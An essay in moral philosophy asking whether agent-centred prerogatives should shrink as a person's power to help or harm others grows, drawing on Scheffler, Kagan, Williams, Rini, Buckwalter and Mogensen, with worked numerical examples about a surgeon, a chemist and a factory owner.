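# Should personal prerogatives stay constant as capabilities grow?

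## What a personal prerogative is and what it would mean for it to shrink

A personal prerogative is a moral permission to pursue one's own interests and projects even when one could do more good by doing something else. Few people would say that an amateur cellist acts wrongly by practising on Saturday when a nearby charity is short of drivers. Philosophers disagree over whether the permission exists, what grounds it and how far it extends. They also ask whether it shrinks as a person gains more power to help others through skill, money or office.

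Much of the modern discussion of prerogatives grew out of the demandingness objection, which is that consequentialism asks too much of people. Consequentialism is the family of theories on which the right act is always the one with the best overall outcome, judged from an impersonal standpoint that gives no one's good extra weight, including the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives an example. On a consequentialist view, spending an evening watching television is wrong if you could do more good at the food bank, and going to the food bank is wrong if you could do more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. A well-off person must keep giving as long as it helps others more than it hurts her, which may be until she is as poor as the people she helps. The objection also applies to some non-consequentialist views. W. D. Ross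 recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but he also held that when none of these is at stake, one must produce the most good one can, which leaves little time for personal pursuits such as playing the cello.

Philosophers dispute how much weight the objection deserves. Shelly Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that most moral philosophers assume, without defending it, that we are permitted to do less than the best. He concluded that if nobody can defend this permission, the mistake may lie in the intuition rather than in consequentialism.

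### Scheffler's formula

The best-known attempt to state the permission exactly is Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Scheffler defined an agent-centred prerogative as a permission to attend to one's own projects even when doing so is *not* the most efficient route to the general good. He grounded it in the fact that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value. He distinguished this prerogative from a permission that consequentialists already offer. Henry Sidgwick had argued that each person knows her own needs best and has the most opportunities to meet them, so looking after oneself is often the most efficient way to add to the general good. John Stuart Mill had argued that most people, "except one in a thousand", are seldom able to benefit the public at large and otherwise need attend only to the few people around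 them. The consequentialist permission depends on how little most people can do for strangers, so it gives the least freedom to the most capable, and hardly any to Mill's one in a thousand.

In the book's second chapter, he proposes that each agent may assign "a certain proportionately greater weight" to her own interests than to other people's. She may then bring about a less-than-best outcome, provided that its shortfall from each better outcome she could have brought about does not exceed, "by more than the specified proportion", the sacrifice that the better outcome would require of her. She is always permitted to do what is best overall, but she is required to do so only if every less-than-best outcome fails this test.

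Kagan found the passage "rather garbled", since on a literal reading it compares the difference between two obscure magnitudes with a proportion. He proposed a plainer version, and Scheffler set out much the same test in an essay of 1992 that the book's revised edition includes. Suppose the agent prefers an act P to some better act A. Let L be the net loss to others if she does P instead of A, and let C be the cost to her of doing A instead of P. She may do P if, for every better act A open to her,

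L ≤ M × C

where M is the weight: how many times more she may count a unit of her own good than a unit of someone else's. If M is 1, the permission disappears and consequentialism is back. If M has no upper limit, the result is egoism, at least wherever helping costs the agent anything.

Scheffler never fixed a value for M, and he called the appearance of mathematical precision "wholly artificial". He also left open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses ten as an example, a weight of two would leave morality very demanding, while a weight of 100 would make it much less so. M also need not be the same for every stake. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) drops the fixed proportion, and on some views the weight rises with the cost to the agent.

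L includes every loss to others, whether the agent inflicts it or merely fails to prevent it. Kagan objected to this. Most people think that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, but any M large enough to secure that result seems large enough to let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler answered that the sacrifices in the two cases are unequal. For nearly anyone, money gained by murder comes with horror, guilt and the risk of prison, so forgoing it is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up $10,000 one already has. He also considered adding a ban on harming others for the sake of one's own less-than-best ends. The dispute matters here because capability includes the power to do harm, but the surgeon in the example below only withholds help.

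### A surgeon's evening off

Let M be 10. A surgeon can take the evening off or go in and treat patients. The evening off is worth 1 unit of well-being to her, but if she takes it, her patients lose 2. Going in would be better overall by 1 unit. But 2 is less than 10 × 1, so she may stay at home.

Now suppose she becomes better at her work, so that she can do k times as much for patients in an evening. Her own stake remains 1. The patients now lose 2k if she stays at home, so she may do so only while 2k ≤ 10.

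| k | Loss to patients (2k) | Her stake, weighted by 10 | May she take the evening off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Yes, at the limit |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | No |
| 50 | 100 | 10 | No |

The permission ends once k exceeds 5. The 1982 wording suggests measuring the whole shortfall between the two outcomes instead, in which case the loss to compare with 10 is 2k − 1 and the cutoff moves to 5.5, but this difference is unimportant. A larger weight would raise the cutoff without removing it. With M at 100, the permission lasts until k reaches 50.

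The surgeon's evening is worth as much to her as it ever was, and she may still count it ten times over. But her latitude, the range of less-than-best acts she is permitted to do, has shrunk because she can now do more good for others. This follows from ordinary weighing, without a separate rule about powerful people. In particular, the example contains no impact cap, a rule that would end the prerogative at a fixed level of effect on others, however much she would have to give up.

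Greater need has the same effect as greater skill. A surgeon of unchanged ability would also lose her evening if an epidemic made the patients six times worse off without her. Anyone who objects to her losing the evening because of greater skill must either object to the epidemic case too or explain why the two differ. It is hard to object to both. Bernard Williams had accused utilitarians of attacking people's integrity, and Scheffler replied to a simple reading of that charge that virtually every moral view short of egoism makes a person's projects dispensable once things get bad enough. A sensible claim of constancy therefore cannot be that the surgeon's evenings are safe in all circumstances.

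### Weight, latitude and total sacrifice

One thing that might stay constant is the weight a person may give her own good. If it does, M is the same for the brilliant surgeon as for the mediocre one, and neither has to count her own good for less because of what she can do. The surgeon in the example has the same M in every row of the table, so a defender of prerogatives who wants only constant weight has no reason to object to the loss of her evening.

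Constant latitude is a much stronger claim. It means that the less-than-best acts open to her when k was 1 remain open when k is 50. Within the formula, this requires the weight to rise with her ability. M must be at least 2k, which is 20 when k is 10 and 100 when k is 50. Raising the weight has an odd consequence. Suppose that two surgeons, one with k at 1 and the other with k at 10, each drive past an accident. Either would lose 1 unit by stopping and would spare a stranger a loss of 15, and any adult could give the help needed. With a weight of 10, both must stop. If the abler surgeon's weight has risen to 20 to protect her evenings, she alone may drive on. Constant latitude thus conflicts with constant weight, and someone who wants constant latitude would do better to secure it by some means other than adjusting M.

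One way to keep a person's latitude constant as her capabilities grow would be to set aside a fixed share of her time in which she may do as she likes. The size of this "protected zone" would not depend on how much good she could do. Scheffler considered the idea and rejected it for two reasons unconnected with capability. It would make her a perfect egoist for half the week and a perfect consequentialist for the other half, when a prerogative is meant to let her lead one coherent life. It would also place no moral limit on what she does in her free half, so a sadist could use it as he pleased. A defender of constant latitude would need a version without these two faults.

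The remaining candidate for what stays constant is the total sacrifice. Suppose that the surgeon has 3,000 free evenings over her career, each worth 1 unit to her, and that the patients' need never decreases. While k is 5 or less, she may keep them all. When k reaches 6, she must give up every one, a total of 3,000 units, though M is still 10. A sacrifice ceiling is an upper limit on the total sacrifice that morality can require of a person over her life. With a ceiling of 600 units and no other sacrifices to count, she would give up 600 evenings and keep 2,400, whether k were 6 or 60. Holding total sacrifice constant means that the ceiling does not rise with capability. Her latitude may still be smaller than it was when k was 1 and she kept all 3,000 evenings, but in this example it never falls below 2,400.

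Defenders of prerogatives often do not specify which of these they mean, and the usual descriptions of the permission shift between them. Kagan, describing the ordinary view that he goes on to question, writes both that "there is a limit to what morality can require of us" and that people have "some room to pursue" their own projects. The first phrase suggests a ceiling and the second suggests latitude, while Scheffler's own formula is about weight. The ambiguity is harmless in most everyday cases, because a person of ordinary means can have all of them at once. It begins to matter when k is large, because an argument that establishes a constant weight may do nothing to protect the surgeon's evening.

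### How capability grows

Capability is how much a person can help or harm others, whatever the source of that power. The surgeon's capability grew because she now does more good per act. Capability can also grow because a person can reach more people or has more frequent chances to help, and these kinds of growth challenge the prerogative in different ways.

Greater reach can shrink a prerogative even if skill stays the same. Suppose the surgeon's own patients still lose only 2 by her absence, but a video link now lets her guide operations in a distant hospital, where an evening of her time would spare people a loss of 12. Staying at home passes the test against her old alternative but fails it against the new one. Since it is permitted only if it passes against every better act open to her, she loses the permission. Adding more options can't restore it, and might remove other permissions.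 Greater reach also weakens Sidgwick's comfort, which rests partly on people's ignorance of what strangers need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a well-off person in a rich country cannot seriously doubt that $1,000 matters less to his family than to the people it would keep from starving.

Two things soften this. First, some philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Fiona Woollard, think that distance, or some other feature that separates a faraway famine from a child drowning in front of you, weakens the duty to help. Peter Singer, Peter Unger and Kagan deny this. If Kamm and Woollard are right, a gain in reach shrinks a person's latitude by less than an equal gain in skill at helping people nearby. Second, L measures the difference that a person's own choice makes. If an equally good colleague would take a doctor's shift, the patients lose nothing by her absence, and she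 may go home however gifted she is. Someone who can reach millions may have less capability in the relevant sense than a village doctor with no one to cover for her, if thousands of others can reach those millions just as well and will do so.

More frequent chances to help have a different effect. Suppose the surgeon loses 1 unit each time she answers an emergency call, and her patients gain 12. With M at 10, she must answer. If one such call comes each year, she gives up 1 unit a year, and if 300 come, she gives up 300. Her total sacrifice grows even though M and the verdict on each call stay the same. Applying the formula to the whole year doesn't release her either, because the ratio of 3,600 units gained to 300 lost is still 12 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about a walker who comes upon one pond after another, each with a drowning child in it: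 a ratio that is tolerable for a single rescue can leave her no time for anything else. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong here is objecting to the total sacrifice, and holding M constant does not answer that objection.

Growth in wealth usually combines all of these. A rich woman's cheque does more good than a poor woman's, she can send it almost anywhere, and she can write another tomorrow.

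### Duties taken on by promise or parenthood

People also lose latitude for reasons unrelated to capability. Suppose the surgeon, with k still at 1, has promised a ward that she will be on call tonight. The formula alone would let her stay at home, since 2 is well under 10. Scheffler suggests that people who make a promise, or otherwise bind themselves voluntarily, ordinarily lose the prerogative to give their own interests more weight than the relevant interests of those they are bound to. The surgeon could still break her promise if that would be better overall, but not just for her own convenience. If so, the weight she may give her own interests against these patients' interests falls from 10 to 1, and she must go in.

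Parenthood narrows the permission in a similar way, though by degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a parent may prefer one unit of her own good to as many as ten for a stranger, but her duty to promote her child's good is five times as strong as her duty to promote a stranger's. She may then prefer one unit for herself to no more than two for her child, regardless of how capable she is.

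In these cases a relationship changes how the agent may weigh her own good against that of particular people, and she usually chose to enter it. When greater capability reduces her latitude, the weights stay the same but the amounts at stake change, often for strangers to whom she has promised nothing. Positions of power tend to bring both changes, so they are easy to confuse. A surgeon who becomes head of a hospital can do more good in an evening than she could before, but she has also accepted duties to its patients and staff. If it seems obvious that she may no longer leave early, the reason may be those duties rather than her greater influence. A fair test of whether prerogatives should stay constant needs someone whose power has grown while her commitments have stayed the same, such as a person who inherits a fortune or a surgeon who becomes more skilled.

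## The opposing view: greater power leaves less room for one's own life

Suppose a chemist could spend her fortnight's holiday making medicine for ten patients, then learns a better method that would let her make enough for a thousand in the same time. Her holiday is worth no more to her than before, and she has made no promises to anyone. If her permission to take it is also unchanged, the additional 990 patients make no difference to what she may do. That is hard to believe, and the case for a shrinking prerogative rests largely on this intuition. As with the surgeon's evening off, if her loss must be weighed against the patients', at some point she will have to stay and work.

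Most people already accept something like this about money, since few think a millionaire does enough by giving what a cleaner gives. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because giving a hundred dollars is also a smaller sacrifice for the millionaire. The chemist's case is stronger evidence because her sacrifice is the same before and after.

### Mill's one in a thousand

Mill's remark about the one person in a thousand was part of his answer to critics who thought utilitarianism set too high a standard by requiring people always to act with society's interests in mind. He replied that most good actions aim at the good of particular people.

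Mill's remark combines a moral claim, that anyone who can benefit the public at large must take the public into account, with a factual claim, that very few people can. Only the factual claim protects private life. If 900 people in every thousand came to have the power that Mill ascribed to one, the same principle would require all 900 to think habitually about the public good.

This may have happened already. In a comment on a blog post discussed below, Patrick Brinich-Langlois claimed that a person on an average income in the United States or Britain could save at least a couple of dozen lives a year. He didn't show how he reached that figure, and it is probably too high, but even two or three lives a year would undermine Mill's factual claim.

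Sidgwick had another argument for private life, which holds up better as power grows. He thought that self-interest motivates most people more than anything else does, so everyone would be worse off if each person cared for others as much as for herself. This could be true of powerful people too, but it justifies only as much self-interest as makes a person useful. The chemist may take a holiday that refreshes her for work, but not an extra week just because she would enjoy it.

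The common belief that our evenings are our own developed among people who could do little for strangers. It may therefore reflect only how little others lost when someone stayed at home. To rely on this belief in the chemist's case, a defender of prerogatives needs some reason to think that it would still hold when much more is at stake.

### Superman's turbine and the enhancement pill

In *Enhanced Consequentialism*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Regina Rini described what such an increase might involve. She began with a comic strip in which consequentialist reasoning obliges Superman to spend his life turning a turbine, though he would rather fight criminals and may find the work miserable. Ordinary people who want time to themselves can say that their choices make little difference to the world, but Superman cannot, because people die every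 second he spends arguing.

Rini added that letting Superman value his own interests a little more than everyone else's would not help, because the loss to others if he stops is so large that his preferences "completely disappear" from the calculation. The same arithmetic applies to Scheffler's formula as much as to strict consequentialism. Suppose Superman loses 1,000 units of well-being by spending his life at the turbine, and M, the weight on his own interests, is 10. He may walk away only if others lose no more than 10,000 units. If the turbine brings one unit to each of a billion people, they lose a billion, and M would have to be a million before he could leave. With a weight of that size, anyone could refuse to give up one unit of her own good unless strangers stood to lose more than a million. One person can lose only so much, but there is no comparable limit on what others can lose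 by his inaction, so for any fixed weight, the permission ends at some degree of power.

Few people are like Superman, but Rini thought that technology might soon bring many people closer to him. Critics sometimes ask consequentialist philosophers why they don't leave philosophy, start a hedge fund and give away the profits. The philosophers can reasonably answer that they would be bad at it. Rini imagined a pill that greatly improves a person's skill with numbers and intuition for probability. Once the pill exists, that answer fails, and a consequentialist philosopher must apparently take the pill and go into finance. Another treatment might make people so strong and hardy that they ought to spend their lives unloading aid pallets in disaster areas. An enhanced person might have to cut ties with her family, or give up painting because enhancement has greatly improved her other work but not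 her painting.

The pill example extends the argument from powers people have to powers they could acquire. The philosopher has no gift for finance when she makes her choice, but she can now take the pill and then manage a fund. Under Scheffler's formula too, she may carry on with philosophy only if doing so passes the test against every better act she could do. A person therefore can't keep her prerogative simply by declining to become more capable.

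Rini, who was never a consequentialist, presented all this as a worry about consequentialism, but said she found it hard to judge whether it was an argument against the theory. Brinich-Langlois thought the comic strip counted just as much against undemanding ethical systems, and asked how anyone could value one person's free time above the lives of millions.

### Replies to Rini

Brinich-Langlois also doubted that the pill would make consequentialism more demanding. If every fund manager can take it, those who were already brilliant become more so, and no sensible investor would leave money with the former philosopher. Rini answered that this argument holds only where people compete. The strong man unloading pallets does good however strong the others are, as long as there are pallets left to unload. She also pointed out that a pill might lift everyone to the same ceiling instead of adding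 to each person's existing talent.

His better objection was that most people in developed countries "already have superpowers of a sort". Utilitarianism requires a person who can save a few lives to do everything they can, and it can require no more of a person who can save a quadrillion. Rini agreed that people already have such power, but said they can for now plausibly claim to make very little difference overall, and that enhancement would make this claim steadily less plausible.

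Brinich-Langlois seems to have the stronger argument here. A life saved is worth just as much to the person saved whether it is one of ten lives at risk or one of ten million, and L in Scheffler's formula is the loss that the agent could prevent, not her share of the world's troubles. But his point also suggests that believers in a moderate prerogative have more reason than utilitarians to care about the effects of growing capability. Strict utilitarianism's demands on a well-off person are already near their maximum. Under a view with a weight of 10 or 100, demands can rise much further, because many people who are now free of them would be bound if they could do more.

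Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Superman should be a scalar consequentialist, who ranks acts from worse to better without drawing a line between right and wrong. Superman could then agree that turning the turbine is the best thing he can do but deny that everything else is wrong. Rini asked what, within consequentialism, could justify choosing a good act over one that is very much better. Hutchinson's suggestion removes the requirement for everyone, including a passer-by who could save a child by getting his shoes wet. It also doesn't hold anything constant, because the chemist's holiday ranks further below the best thing she could do as her power grows.

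Another commenter, Matt, argued that very high expectations discourage people from doing anything, which gives utilitarians a utilitarian reason to ask for less. Rini considered this a form of what Sidgwick called esoteric morality, in which theorists tell the public one thing while knowing that people really ought to do another. Anyone troubled by Superman's fate would still be troubled that he really ought to turn the turbine, whatever we tell him. She also doubted that ordinary people would be discouraged, since they know they can't fly and need not feel guilty because someone else has to do what they could not. And if the enhanced did enough good, it would outweigh any good lost through discouragement.

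Rini conceded that the problem might go away if enhancement spread widely enough, because the poorest people would become better off and there would be less for any one person to do. Until then, only fairly well-off people could afford enhancement, and the burden would fall on them.

### Experiments on ability and obligation

The case for shrinking personal prerogatives rests on the idea that what people ought to do depends on what they can do. Philosophers have long accepted one version of this idea, "ought implies can," which holds that nobody is obligated to do what they cannot do. They often defend the principle as part of common sense, and psychologists and philosophers have tested whether it is. In *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, Wesley Buckwalter reviewed their experiments and concluded that ordinary English speakers reject the principle.

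In one study, Buckwalter and John Turri told participants about Michael, who is alone in a secluded part of a park when a small girl falls into a pond. Half read that Michael can swim well enough to save her, and half that a sudden paralysis in his legs prevents him. Participants then chose one of four statements about whether he was obligated to save her and whether he was able to. When Michael could swim, 83% said that he was obligated and able. When he was paralysed, 78% said that he was obligated but unable. Participants did not blame the paralysed Michael for the girl's death, but they were divided about blaming the Michael who could have saved her. The pattern persisted when Michael had been paralysed since birth, so participants can't have meant only that he was obligated until his legs failed.

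Other teams found similar results with broken promises. Vladimir Chituc and colleagues described a man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema but cannot get there in time, either because his car breaks down or because he has deliberately dawdled. Participants tended to say that he still ought to get there in time when he was at fault, and to deny it when he was not. Their judgments about what he ought to do correlated with their judgments of blame, but not with their judgments about what he could do.

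The evidence is mixed. Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa replicated the finding that most people call an agent "obligated but unable". But when they worded the question differently, a large majority said that the agent's inability was why he was not obligated. Buckwalter takes this to show that ability and obligation are connected in some way in ordinary thought, though not by strict entailment. Most of the experiments he reviews tested English speakers in the United States.

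The larger problem with applying these experiments to prerogatives is that they compare people who can do something with people who can't. None compares a person who could save one stranger with a person who could save a hundred by making the same sacrifice. "Ought implies can" is a claim about the limit of obligation. Even if it were true, it would not follow that people who can do more must do more. If it is false, obligations may exceed our abilities, but they need not grow with them. Michael's story also mentions no serious sacrifice in helping, and without one the question of a prerogative does not arise. To test the chemist's case, researchers could keep her holiday the same, vary the number of patients, and ask people at what point, if any, she must stay.

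### Impact caps

The argument so far has relied on weighing, but an impact cap does not depend on C, the cost to the agent. It adds the condition L ≤ T to the test L ≤ M × C, and T stays the same whatever the value of C. The table shows the effect of a cap of 50 when the weight M is 10, in cases where helping would be better overall.

| Loss to others (L) | Cost to the agent (C) | Weight of 10 alone | Weight of 10 and a cap of 50 |
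|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | May decline | May decline |
| 60 | 1 | Must help | Must help |
| 40 | 20 | May decline | May decline |
| 60 | 20 | May decline | Must help |

The cap changes only the last verdict. With these numbers, it can make a difference only to people who would lose more than 5 units by helping, because the weight has already removed everyone else's permission by the time L reaches 50. A cap thus takes permissions away only from those who would lose the most by helping. The chemist's case doesn't support a cap, because that argument compared what she would lose with what her patients would lose. Under a cap, her loss no longer counts once theirs is large enough.

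Philosophers rarely defend a cap on prerogatives explicitly. The nearest thing to one is what Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when a choice has very high stakes, prerogatives and prohibitions tend to be insignificant in comparison, so one ought simply to do what is best. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had argued that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future. To conclude that people *ought* to choose that option, they needed a principle that sets prerogatives aside.

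Mogensen points out that "high stakes" is ambiguous. If it means stakes high enough to dwarf any prerogative, the principle is true by definition and does not tell us when it applies. If it means only that a lot of value is at stake, the principle comes close to an impact cap. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the principle "extremely modest" and compares it with the moderate view that even the most serious moral prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. But the version it quotes from Greaves and MacAskill applies only where the personal prerogatives are "comparatively minor", so how much the agent must sacrifice still seems to matter. The principle is modest if read as a form of weighing, but much less so if read as a cap.

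Mogensen thinks the principle is false on the second reading. He uses a case from T. M. Scanlon in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him no matter how many viewers are watching. But if enough small pleasures can add up to more than one great harm, adding viewers can make the broadcast as valuable as we like. It can then be wrong to do what is best overall even when an enormous amount is at stake.

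Mogensen uses a chain of comparisons to answer the objection that freeing Jones is the better outcome, however large the audience. It would be better to spare many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, and better still to spare a larger number a pain slightly milder than that. Enough such steps lead to a vast crowd whose football match is interrupted, and if "better than" is transitive, sparing the crowd is better than sparing Jones. Mogensen thinks the chain does not show that we *ought* to leave Jones there, because non-consequentialists have good reason to deny that "ought to do this rather than that" is transitive.

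If Mogensen is right, whether a prerogative ends depends on how much each person stands to lose, as well as on the total loss. A comedian who could slightly cheer up fifty million viewers by working through her holiday would then have a stronger claim to her own time than the chemist, even if the two totals are equal. The same reasoning may help a donor whose gift would give each of a huge number of future people a tiny chance of a great benefit, since Greaves and MacAskill themselves note that some would count such chances as trivial benefits. But it doesn't help the chemist, whose patients each need the medicine badly, and it helps Superman little if someone dies for each second he spends off the turbine.

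### The power to harm

Capability includes the power to harm people as well as to help them, and the case for limits is strongest here. Greater power strengthens Kagan's objection that the formula would let a man kill his rich uncle for an inheritance. Suppose the owner of a small factory gains 1 unit by dumping waste in a river, and people downstream lose 8. With M at 10, the formula lets him do it. If he later owns a thousand such factories on a thousand rivers, he gains 1,000 units by dumping and others lose 8,000. The ratio is still 8 to 1, so the formula still lets him do it. A constant weight puts no limit on the total harm a person may do, as long as his gains grow in proportion. Raising the weight along with capability, to protect the leisure of able people, would be even worse, because at a weight of 100 he could dump waste even if others lost a hundred times what he gained.

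Scheffler answered Kagan in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an essay first published in 1992. His argument that murder for money places heavy burdens on the murderer is part of a more general point that refraining from harm usually demands much less of people than preventing it. Saving people from starvation in distant countries would take a great deal of money, while refraining from posting them poisoned food takes almost nothing. So giving one's own interests enough weight to excuse not saving these people need not permit poisoning them.

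He then considered a man who could kill without qualms. The formula seems to favor such a man, since only people with scruples would suffer too much from the killing for it to be worth it. Scheffler replied that some of the harms to the killer, such as the risk of prison, do not depend on having a conscience, and that a lack of qualms does not prove that killing is really in a person's interest. These replies are weaker against the factory owner, because powerful people can often do harm at a distance, through employees and within the law, and so escape most of the horror, disgrace and punishment that Scheffler lists.

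Scheffler's second reply concerned what happens when many people act alike. A world in which people regularly killed for gain would be catastrophic, while a world in which they seldom spend large sums on saving strangers is bad but bearable, and is roughly the one we have. But the formula applies to one act at a time, and no single killing causes the catastrophe. Scheffler therefore suggested that one might weigh rules instead, and adopt a rule against harming others for less-than-best ends if its benefits outweighed the burden on agents. He admitted that someone would still have to explain how to balance benefits against burdens for rules.

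Finally, he considered writing the ban into the prerogative itself. A "no-harm" prerogative lets people give their own interests extra weight only if they do not harm others in pursuit of less-than-best ends. It would still permit a harm that led to the best outcome overall, whereas the ordinary view is that some harms are wrong even then. Scheffler had proposed this version in his 1977 doctoral dissertation but dropped it because he thought any reason to forbid harming for one's own gain would equally be a reason to forbid harming for the greater good. By 1992, he no longer found that objection decisive. He suggested that prohibitions on harm are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent it. This could justify forbidding harm in pursuit of less-than-best ends without showing that harms that produce the best result are wrong. He thought this argument had considerable force,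 but claimed only to have shown that a no-harm prerogative is a consistent position.

If it is also correct, the factory owner must stop at the first river, whatever he stands to gain from the other 999. The chemist's position does not change, because she harms nobody by going on holiday.

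## Integrity and personal projects

The chemist harms nobody by going on holiday, but her patients lose a great deal, so a defender of her permission to go has to explain why she may give her own interests more weight than theirs. One explanation developed from Bernard Williams's charge that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity. Williams made the charge in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism. He used "integrity" to mean something like wholeness rather than honesty, where a person's actions come from convictions and attachments that she recognises as her own.

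### George and the weapons laboratory

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go ahead anyway. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist without such scruples, who would probably advance the research faster.

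Williams thought that utilitarians must tell George to take the job, and must find that answer obvious, because George's family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Many people doubt that this could be the right answer, and Williams tried to explain why.

Williams starts from the utilitarian view that an act should be judged by the state of affairs that results. It then makes no difference in itself whether George does something bad or fails to stop someone else from doing it, an idea Williams called negative responsibility. If the other chemist speeds up the research because George turned down the post, then to a utilitarian George is as responsible for that as for anything he does himself.

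Williams then asked what there is for a utilitarian to promote. People cannot all aim only at happiness, because happiness comes from being absorbed in something else, so they need projects of their own. Some of these are desires for necessities or matters of taste. Others are what Williams called commitments, the projects a person identifies with most deeply. His examples include a person, a cause, a career, "one's own genius" and the pursuit of danger.

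A utilitarian can count the satisfaction people get from their commitments, but when George decides what to do, his own commitments count no more than anyone else's. Because another man is eager to develop weapons, the calculation favours George's taking the job, so he must take it despite his opposition. Williams asked how anyone could regard a project around which he has built his life as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one". Someone who did would be acting on a calculation settled largely by other people's projects rather than on his own convictions.

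A utilitarian could reply that George's distress also counts, and might be great enough to change the answer. Williams doubted that a consistent utilitarian could give it much weight. If taking the job is otherwise best, then by utilitarian standards George's distress rests on a mistake. Williams compared it to the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the presence of a harmless minority, which utilitarians would be embarrassed to count as a reason for removing the minority. More importantly, George opposes the work because he thinks it is wrong, not because it makes him uncomfortable. If he treated that belief as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings, he would already have given it up.

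Williams did not claim that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that one could find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions. Nikhil Venkatesh points out that Williams was also trying to persuade people who do not already believe that one should never kill or assist with such weapons.

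### Why capable people would lose their projects first

Suppose two sisters have built their lives around compiling a dictionary of their grandmother's dying language, and one of them is also a gifted epidemiologist. On a utilitarian view, each sister may work on the dictionary only while there is nothing more useful she could do. The epidemiologist must therefore stop whenever she is needed to fight an outbreak, which is nearly always. Yet the dictionary matters as much to her as to her sister. If having to drop it whenever she could do more good elsewhere would alienate her sister from her own actions, it would alienate the epidemiologist too, and she would have to drop it far more often. A defender of constancy can infer that the epidemiologist should not lose, because of her skill, a protection that her sister keeps.

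Williams did not draw this inference. He agreed that utilitarians need some limit on their apparently boundless obligation to improve the world, but he treated this as a separate question from the one his examples raise. In both examples, the agent's refusal has bad consequences because of what another person intends to do, and Williams thought the difference between my projects and someone else's is what matters here. The epidemiologist has to leave her dictionary because of a virus and her own skill, not because of another person's projects.

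Scheffler widened the objection to cover such cases. In his version, consequentialists make a person's freedom to pursue her own projects depend too closely on the state of the world, whether or not other people caused that state. This version applies to the epidemiologist, but it doesn't protect her projects in all circumstances, since almost every view short of egoism allows them to be overridden when things are bad enough. Williams's own verdict on Jim supports this. The strongest form of the inference therefore fails, because it would let the epidemiologist stay with her dictionary through any epidemic. Most people would expect her sister to stop too, if she could end an epidemic by doing so.

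A more modest form of the inference depends on what exactly damages a person's integrity. If the damage comes from having to hold a project on the condition that the totals allow it, the sisters are equally badly off, since the condition applies to both even if only one ever has to stop. If it comes from actually having to stop, the epidemiologist suffers more. But her complaint is then about how often she has to give up her work, and so about her total sacrifice, not about being allowed to give the dictionary less weight than her sister may.

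### The independence of the personal point of view

According to Scheffler, consequentialism differs from other non-egoistic views in requiring people to give time and energy to their projects in strict proportion to the projects' impersonal value. People do not come to care about things in this way. The sisters didn't take up the dictionary after finding that it was the most valuable thing they could do, and they care about it far more than its value to the world would warrant. An impersonal calculation, even one that included the disappointment they would feel if the dictionary failed, would not fully capture their concern for it. Scheffler called this the independence of the personal point of view and argued that it provides a rationale for a prerogative.

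He first considered how a consequentialist might accept the same fact about people but draw a different conclusion. If it matters that people have their own projects, the best outcome is one in which as many people as possible pursue theirs as successfully as possible, and everyone should help bring it about. The epidemiologist must then leave her dictionary so that thousands of others can live to finish their own projects. Such a consequentialist can claim to take people's projects more seriously than a defender of prerogatives, who is willing to let those thousands of projects fail.

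Scheffler called this the maximization strategy and contrasted it with a liberation strategy, which lets people give their own projects more attention than the projects' impersonal value would justify. On both strategies, the independence of the personal point of view matters because it affects what makes a life go well. On the liberation strategy, it also matters because of what it shows about how people act and what moves them. Scheffler thought both strategies were rational and did not try to prove that either was better. He claimed only that a prerogative is one rational response to a real feature of persons.

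This rationale fits a constant weight. The epidemiologist's skill has not changed how she cares about the dictionary, so if her sister may count it ten times over, nothing about the epidemiologist's point of view suggests that she should count it only twice. But an equal weight does not guarantee that she may continue her work, just as it did not guarantee the surgeon's evening off. Her sister may stay with the dictionary if her only alternative is to teach evening classes, while the epidemiologist must leave it once an outbreak is serious enough.

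The case for a constant weight is only a presumption. Scheffler acknowledged that his rationale does not settle what form the prerogative should take, and that allowing an egoist to pursue her own projects without limit might address the same concern. Something else has to justify the limits, and it might justify stricter limits for capable people. But anyone who wants to give the epidemiologist a lower weight than her sister needs a reason other than how she cares about the dictionary, since they both care about it in the same way.

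The formula also leaves out part of what Williams was defending. It measures a project by C, the agent's loss from giving it up, but Williams denied that the moral importance of a deep commitment depends on how much the person would lose without it. Multiplying George's loss by ten makes it count for more, but it is still weighed against everything else in the sum. Someone who fully accepts Williams's argument may therefore want stronger protection than any weight can give.

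### Commitments and comforts

That stronger protection would cover much less of a person's life. Williams thought that for many sorts of projects, it is perfectly reasonable to answer that the utilitarian sum has already counted them. He found this answer inadequate only for commitments, which a person takes seriously "at the deepest level, as what his life is about". He allowed that a commitment might be what only one section of a life is about. But an evening of television does not qualify, and the chemist's extra week on the beach would qualify only if it mattered to something deeper, such as her marriage.

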